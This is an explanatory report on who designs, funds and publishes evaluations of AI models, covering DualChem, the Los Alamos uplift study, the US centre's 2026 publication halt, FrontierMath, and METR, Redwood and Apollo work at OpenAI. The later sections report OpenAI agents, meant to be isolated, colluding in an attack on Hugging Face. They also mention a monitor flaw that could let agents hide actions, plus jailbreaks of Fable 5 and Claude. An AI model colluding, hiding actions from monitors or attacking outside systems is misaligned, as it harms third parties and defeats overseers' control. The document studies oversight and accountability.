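
Scale and the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced their partnership in February 2025. It is a CRADA, the type of joint research agreement that NIST also uses for its AI consortium. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf.

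The original plan was broader than DualChem and less focused on security. Scale AI announced that the two sides would jointly develop tests in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could have Scale test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad, so they could have withheld bad results from the government.

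The first published test, on chemistry, came 20 months later. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The government's part in writing the questions and answers is less clear.

Experts curated the questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, but FedScoop does not say who employed either group. DualChem seems to have no public paper or dataset page, so no author list shows whether government chemists wrote any of the questions or whether the US centre counts as an author. A paper in Scale's usual format would settle this by naming the authors' employers. Scale Labs' *Papers*, the company's research list, does so for many joint projects, including one with the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

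Scale has kept data from DualChem private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Fenkell called this key to a trustworthy test, but did not say whether Scale, the government or both hold it. Unless the US centre has a copy, the government cannot test next year's models without Scale, even though it helped to build the test. Secrecy also depends on the developers, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

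### A company with customers on both sides

Scale's main business is selling training data to the companies whose models it tests. It became known for labelling data for Google, OpenAI and other large developers, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). A company that holds secret test questions has to keep them separate from the training data it sells, since even a few similar examples could raise a customer's score.

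Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025 and apparently still holds that stake. Fortune (2025) reported the price as $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's AI team. The stake carries no voting rights, and Scale said it would remain independent, but it expected to do substantially more business with Meta.

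The US institute had signed its agreement four months before that deal, so no developer partly owned its partner at the time. The centre continued the partnership after the deal. FedScoop doesn't name the models Scale tested or give individual scores, so readers cannot check whether Meta's models were included or how they compared with their rivals.

Some of Meta's competitors may have left Scale. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, an analysis by a firm that researches private companies, reports that Google planned to spend about $200 million on Scale's services in 2025 before pulling back. If that is right, Scale now has less reason to please Google and more reason to please Meta.

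Scale also sells to governments. The US Defense Department hired it in 2024 to work out how to test large language models, and in October 2025 it announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025). In July 2026, Scale appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive and reported expanded business with US and foreign governments (Scale AI, 2026). Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) described the appointment as a sign that Scale wanted to be an enterprise AI company and not just a data firm.

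DualChem is therefore a sample of the kind of test Scale would like to sell more widely. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. As a supplier of tests, Scale benefits when officials believe that models are dangerous enough to need testing, but it also supplies training data and benefits when its customers' models do well. These interests are opposed, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

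The US centre still had good reasons to use Scale. The centre is small, and Scale has experience building difficult tests, including one of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. In 2025 the company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to give the centre the questions, so that it doesn't pay for the same work twice.

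### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their study on 10 July 2024. OpenAI (2024) presented it as research on how scientists could use AI safely, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) stressed that AI might help non-experts create a biological threat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI* pointed out the contrast at the time.

OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" on written tasks related to biological threats. But someone can describe a laboratory procedure correctly and still be unable to carry it out. The new study was to measure how much GPT-4o, which could also use voice and images, improved people's success and accuracy in harmless laboratory work. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first experiment was to get genetically engineered *E. coli* bacteria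 to produce insulin. OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices.

Neither announcement says who proposed the design. Both say the study would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking and managing dangerous abilities, which suggests OpenAI had a large influence at the start. Later accounts give most of the credit to the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) credits OpenAI with providing the models and insights into how they function, and the laboratory with providing technical expertise and experimental design.

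*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results of a pilot study with ten participants. All four authors worked at Los Alamos, and they credit two of the four with the idea. The laboratory paid for the work from its research budget. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the authors thank two OpenAI employees for technical help and discussions.

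The participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The scientists randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use ChatGPT o1 as well. Over three days, each participant had to insert a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, make them produce the protein and prepare a sample. The scientists then tested each sample for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer. Anyone who failed could try again.

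| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet | Chance of such a gap if ChatGPT had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 50% |
| Produced detectable proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the chance of a gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favour if ChatGPT made no difference, calculated from the published counts with Fisher's exact test. None of the gaps is close to statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for significant results. If ChatGPT raised first-attempt success from 20 to 60 per cent, a study would need roughly 20 to 30 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

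The bottom row is the strictest test because it excludes one person in each group who finished every step but made no detectable proinsulin. The paper defines success as detecting proinsulin, but its summary of the results gives the higher counts of three and four.

The design could have hidden a real effect because experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, and because the task was too easy. Almost nobody should be able to complete a good uplift task without AI, but most of the internet group finished this one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a larger trial that also found no statistically significant advantage on its most demanding measure.

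The scientists learned more by watching people work. They had begun with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, but participants found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, but such refusals would also inconvenience many students.

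The published study differed considerably from the one OpenAI had announced, as it used another model and included no experts. It also took 17 months, and o1 was about a year old when the results came out. The authors accept that nobody can run a trial like this for every new model.

### Control over the two tests

| Kind of control | DualChem | Los Alamos study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Government chose the subject; Scale built the test | Los Alamos conceived it; OpenAI supplied models and advice |
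| Interpretation | Scale gave the first public account, though it says analysis is the government's job | Los Alamos scientists |
| Publication | Scale | Los Alamos scientists |
| Still unknown | Who wrote the questions and who holds the withheld data | Whether OpenAI commented on a draft |

Fenkell said the government has to analyse the results and make any policy decisions. But Scale released the scores and explained them to the press, and FedScoop quoted two Scale employees and nobody from the US centre. The centre had by then stopped publishing its own assessments of models, so the public learned about the work from the private partner. Scale could decide which findings to mention, and it had little reason to publicise a test that made its best customers look bad.

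The Los Alamos paper, by contrast, gives each participant's result, so readers can find the study's weaknesses for themselves. But Los Alamos, the government partner, overstated the danger in its own publicity. Its July 2025 article said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", whereas the paper says only that the results are consistent with uplift. Three days after the date on the paper, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described the partnership with Los Alamos but gave no results. The same post says that OpenAI's models run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so the laboratory also uses the products of the company whose model it tested.

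Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a way to combine the two methods. Scientists would run large laboratory trials to find out where AI helps people, then write quick tests of those points for each new model. Scale does not appear to have based DualChem on such trials, so it is unknown whether a model with a higher score would be more helpful in the lab. The pilot gives a reason to doubt that it would. In the internet group, four of the five participants passed the first day at the first attempt, but only one of those four passed the second day, when they had to pick out a colony, grow it to the right density and start protein production, although instructions for all of these steps are easy to find online.

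## How the US government took over the publication of results in 2026

Scale AI, rather than the US centre, presented DualChem publicly in October 2026. Four months earlier, White House officials had reportedly told the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. A few days before this was reported, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which put security agencies in charge of a new classified process for testing the hacking abilities of the most advanced models. The centre kept testing models, but other officials now had a say in what it could publish.

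### Five public reports from more than 40 evaluations

The centre claimed in May 2026 to have completed more than 40 evaluations, but few had led to a public report. On 4 June, NIST's list of the centre's news included four reports, two on the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 and two on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The list omitted a fifth, on Kimi K2 Thinking by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it may have omitted others.

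The published share of five out of 40 is a rough figure because a single report can cover several models. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, according to NIST. If it counted each of those seven models as a separate evaluation, the published share would be higher.

Only the 2024 reports cover models from companies that had signed testing agreements. DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models are open-weight, so the centre did not need permission to test them. It seems to have published no report on a partner's model between December 2024 and the halt in June 2026, and the halt cannot explain that gap of about 18 months. The Trump administration had asked the centre to study competition with foreign AI, so the centre may have moved staff to Chinese models. The renegotiated agreements may also have limited what it could publish.

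These reports did include American models for comparison. The last evaluation before the halt, which NIST published on 1 May, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,260. On the centre's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times better odds. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

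Such results are useful to politicians as well as engineers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the September 2025 evaluation to praise American AI and the president's policy. The centre had found that the American models did better on every test, but it had not tested a newer model that DeepSeek released that same week. According to NIST, the Kimi evaluation also included a "CCP alignment score", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

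### The instruction to stop

The White House's first reported intervention in the centre's publications concerned the announcement of its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website that month without explanation. The announcement was missing from NIST's list on 4 June and still missing in late November.

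The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing the executive order. The same people said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had since told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

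The claim about who gave the instruction therefore depends on unnamed sources. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The evidence that publication was interrupted is stronger, since the Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking about it in August.

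Some officials resented the change and told the Journal that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June also left the centre out of its section on AI threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the memorandum directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Those agencies, like the centre, therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose models they test.

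### Section 3 of the executive order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the new process. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST.

The agencies must write a classified test of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, which the developer and the government choose together, are meant to be organisations that can use early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

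A developer can offer the government up to 30 days of testing before it releases a model to partners, and that release may come well before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could start testing as early as 30 January, two months before the public could use it.

Industry had some influence on the time limit. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, and NIST has a part in section 3 through the secretary.

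Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licence or approval requirement for new models. But the threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A company that never asks could release a dangerous model that the government has not tested. The Congressional Research Service is similarly concerned that the process will have gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

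The order gives the director of the NSA the final decision on the threshold, after consulting other officials. It does not name anyone else to decide whether a particular model is above the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the standard and applies it. That is the most natural reading, though the text is slightly ambiguous because the sentence naming the director directly follows the words about setting the threshold.

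Section 3 has no provision for publishing results. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government's access to a model is subject to non-disclosure rules. A developer could therefore learn how its model performed without its customers being able to find out. The order does not specify whether the developer may publish the result itself.

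The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either.

### How much secrecy the security case supports

There are good reasons to classify some of this work. Published details can help attackers and let developers train on the test questions. A hostile intelligence service could also use a ranking of models by hacking ability to decide which one to steal.

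The danger was also growing. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that AI agents had broken into real companies by August.

These reasons apply best to test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws. They are weaker for a percentage score, and they hardly apply to biology or chemistry, because section 3 covers only cyber abilities. But the reported halt applied to the centre's model assessments in general. According to NIST, the centre is still formally responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

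The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the tests should stay classified but objects that nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch those agencies' mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, assess the standards independently. The centres' staff already work with classified information, and their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra review would take time, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

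This would help with technical errors. A research centre could notice, for example, that a software fault had caused a test to underrate a model. But these centres depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. The public would still not see the results.

The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This request should be easier to accept, since a list of qualifications for a power company or a bank would not help anyone attack a network. Publishing the criteria would also matter commercially, because a trusted partner gets to use a powerful model before its competitors do.

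### What the centre published after June

By 24 November, NIST's list had new entries on three Chinese models, as well as guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, but no new entries on models from American developers. The Associated Press therefore made too broad a claim when it wrote that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

| Reports on named models | American partners | Chinese developers |
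|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | 3: DeepSeek (three models in one report), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| From the halt to 24 November 2026 | None | 3: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and apparently GLM-5.3 |

The centre published as many reports on Chinese models in under six months as it had in total before then. The halt may have been brief for these models, or officials may have approved exceptions.

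CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt. The report is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still revising it on the day of release. It does not identify who approved it.

The report includes scores for American models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, is public and measures how far a model can develop attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57.2 per cent of the available marks, GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 per cent and GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent. By publishing how well named American models could hack, the government made it harder to argue that such scores must always stay secret.

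The centre ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, a configuration unavailable to the public. It still had special access to its partners' models in the summer of 2026, and neither secrecy rules nor its agreements prevented it from publishing these scores. Anthropic and OpenAI may have given permission, or the agreements may not require it.

The centre did not bias the tests against the Chinese model. It checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results, and it used Z.ai's recommended instructions on the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 per cent. On one of those tests GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 95.0 per cent, a gap within the margin of error. Any bias came from the choice of which model to test. In a report on GLM-5.2, the centre could show that American models were ahead, but it had no reason to examine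 whether an American model was ready for release.

The next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came six days later. It used The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

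Two other models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. The best completion rate had therefore roughly doubled since April, when Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten, but the text of the report does not name either model. The report gives a precise result for the Chinese model and only a group average for the American ones, although the American models were more dangerous.

Publication also lets outsiders check the testers' work. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21.4 per cent in the centre's own earlier report. The difference is almost three times the margin of error in the earlier report, and neither report explains it. A change in how the testers ran the model is a likely cause, but outsiders could not have asked about it if both scores had been secret.

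### The decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The government made important decisions about American models while the centre was silent about them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government soon restricted it over a jailbreak that made it useful for cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic made the model available worldwide again the next day.

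The Commerce Department formally issued the export controls on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and several business leaders. The centre was only "peripherally involved" and its tests had little influence, although its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the models' technical abilities. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

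OpenAI had a similar experience in June, when it postponed the GPT-5.6 models while officials reviewed the security risks. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, relayed an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. The launch was due on 9 July. Transformer again describes the centre's role as peripheral, and Holmberg does not identify who did the testing. The centre's staff may have done much of it with little influence on the decision.

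Both decisions came before the voluntary process existed, since the agencies had until 1 August to design it. NIST's list has no assessment of Fable, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot compare the government's actions with a government test. The restriction on Fable may have been a sensible response to a serious jailbreak or an overreaction to a minor one. On 8 July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups wanted more openness from the government, and that civilian and intelligence agencies appeared poorly coordinated.

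According to Transformer, the developers' system cards include the UK institute's findings on these models but list no vulnerabilities found by the US centre. The US centre may have found some and asked the companies not to publish them. Or it may have had less time or fewer people, or found less.

### The unpublished framework and the White House

Stanciuc cited an unnamed White House official on 4 August as saying that the voluntary framework was ready by its deadline. Talks with the companies about next steps were under way. The text was not public, so outsiders could not tell how a company joins, how long it waits for an answer or what happens if it disputes a result.

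The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request US government records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the beginning of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it would not release key documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* based its account on the office's letter, so this refusal is better documented than the halt in June.

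The executive order requires the government to classify the benchmarking process but not the framework with developers. The government could black out any clauses that might reveal how the tests work. Publishing a deadline or an appeals procedure seems unlikely to help a hacker.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

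If the Commerce official is right, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June, which would make the halt look less like an outside takeover. But the Journal's sources described a struggle for control, and a Commerce official has a reason to present the arrangement as the department's own idea.

In November, the Associated Press described the staff's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings, partly to please the technology industry, though the article gives no example of a changed finding. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement is hard for Congress to supervise because there may be no written rule about who approves a report.

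Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, had a different objection. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A classified test of hacking ability would not reveal, for instance, whether an AI agent sends false information to the police, as one did in Philadelphia in 2026.

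### Why OpenAI wanted a stronger centre

OpenAI was one of the centre's main defenders. In early June 2026 it published a policy plan that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to the Journal's sources in the Hindustan Times article. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

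OpenAI opposed the centre's decline, which a company that wanted weak oversight might have welcomed. It may have valued competent testers who already knew its models. But analysts told the Journal that security officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release. The centre had no power to do that, so OpenAI could also reasonably prefer to deal with the centre for this reason. Reports of OpenAI's lobbying cover the centre's resources and authority, and do not mention any request that it resume publishing results on OpenAI's models.

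David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that excessive testing by any agency could slow companies down. People sympathetic to industry thus disagreed about the centre, so developers as a group are unlikely to have planned the halt. On the available evidence, control over publication moved from a technical agency to political and security officials in the same government.

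Developers could still benefit from this change. In 2024 the centre had published a report under its own name showing that known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards. By late 2026, the US government published no equivalent report on new American models, so customers who wanted to check a developer's claims had to rely on the developer's system card, private evaluators or the UK institute.

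## Evaluations that developers pay for or host

Developers pay some private evaluators and give others desks in their offices, which makes these evaluators seem less independent. But the evaluators have often published the terms they work under, whereas NIST has withheld its testing memoranda.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers can catch blind spots as well as add credibility. A bad result would not make a developer more credible, so the contract has to settle in advance how bad results will be handled.

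### FrontierMath and its owner

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept them private.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a record of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public had not known until then that OpenAI was paying for the test.

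Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding either. A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described how they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors. They took these precautions to prevent leaks, but OpenAI was entitled to most of the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received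 shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI therefore had no veto over scores, but for several weeks it did control whether readers knew who had paid for the test.

The contract only partly explains why the mathematicians did not know who was funding the work. An Epoch employee first wrote on LessWrong that the contract had "specifically prevented" the organisation from disclosing the funding source. Epoch later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, without naming the company, but not systematically. Epoch accepted the blame for not telling all of them and for not negotiating harder over disclosure.

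The employee wrote as if Epoch could already use the 50 held-out problems to check OpenAI's results. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the 25 per cent score. He personally believed the score but could not vouch for it.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters on LessWrong wanted the promise in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted this would help, because outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

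Some commenters worried that a company could use FrontierMath to guide its research even if it were banned from training on the problems. It could, for example, train 20 small models by different methods, run them all on FrontierMath and adopt the method that scores best, which its rivals could not do. The commenters offered no evidence that OpenAI had done this.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they started work. It later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", and committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving all AI companies equal access. These commitments came too late to apply to Tier 4, a harder set of problems then in preparation, to which OpenAI again had exclusive access.

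Money helps explain why Epoch accepted such terms. It had approached several potential funders before agreeing with OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch's list of donations includes one grant specifically for the benchmark, $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements.

The benchmark has since lost most of its use as a measure of the best models. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the top score was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors probably survived longer because the problems were secret and few outside mathematicians could read them. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's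 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

So the company that commissioned the test had also beaten it. Its access to the problems cannot fully explain the result, since it presumably had the same access when the best score was 5 per cent.

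### A biology trial with industry money

Industry money also funded Active Site's trial of AI help for beginners in a biology laboratory, the largest of its kind, but on better terms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

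The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal and a stocked laboratory, but no protocol. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

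The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier labs, funded the study along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help designing and running it. Developers would benefit from a finding that their models give novices little help, so the safeguards against their influence matter.

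According to the paper, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers publicly registered the trial and its main measure before it began. During the trial, they registered a detailed statistical plan before the analysts knew which participants had used AI. An independent statistician assigned the groups using random numbers from a public NIST service at times fixed in advance, so nobody could redraw the groups without being noticed.

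Registration mattered because a team free to choose its main result after seeing the data could have announced either that AI helps novices grow cells or that it does not help them make a virus. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a significant difference.

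The researchers changed some rules during the study. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach the original. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one. Because the plan was registered, readers can also see that the figure changed.

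The trial's main measure was too hard. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 were safe, and weaker evidence about their successors.

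The least clear term concerns publication. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing and then "authorized publication". Hong and colleagues name ten members, including one representative each from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, but do not explain how the board made decisions, so it is unclear whether the industry's representative could have blocked the paper. Such a board is useful for keeping dangerous laboratory details out of print, but the funders did not need a vote on anything else.

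### METR's investigations at OpenAI

A trial of this kind needs only finished models. Evaluators who investigate how a developer trains and monitors its models usually have to work inside the company, where the developer also controls the building, the computers and the files.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR was able to publish these findings even though they are embarrassing for OpenAI.

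The assessment's weakness was how little time the assessors had. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If the three had split 70,000 items between them over six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

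They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The schedule limited what the report could establish without OpenAI having to edit it.

The publication terms were stricter in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI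 told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the removals, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed minor details or the most worrying findings. METR and Redwood had agreed to these terms and said they expected more openness in future.

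### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes common procedures for access, staff interviews, disputes and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the work also supports OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

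Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest assignment with a published length. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will test four claims: that training does not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred when OpenAI uses the models internally, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it.

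OpenAI will provide code, training data and partly trained versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

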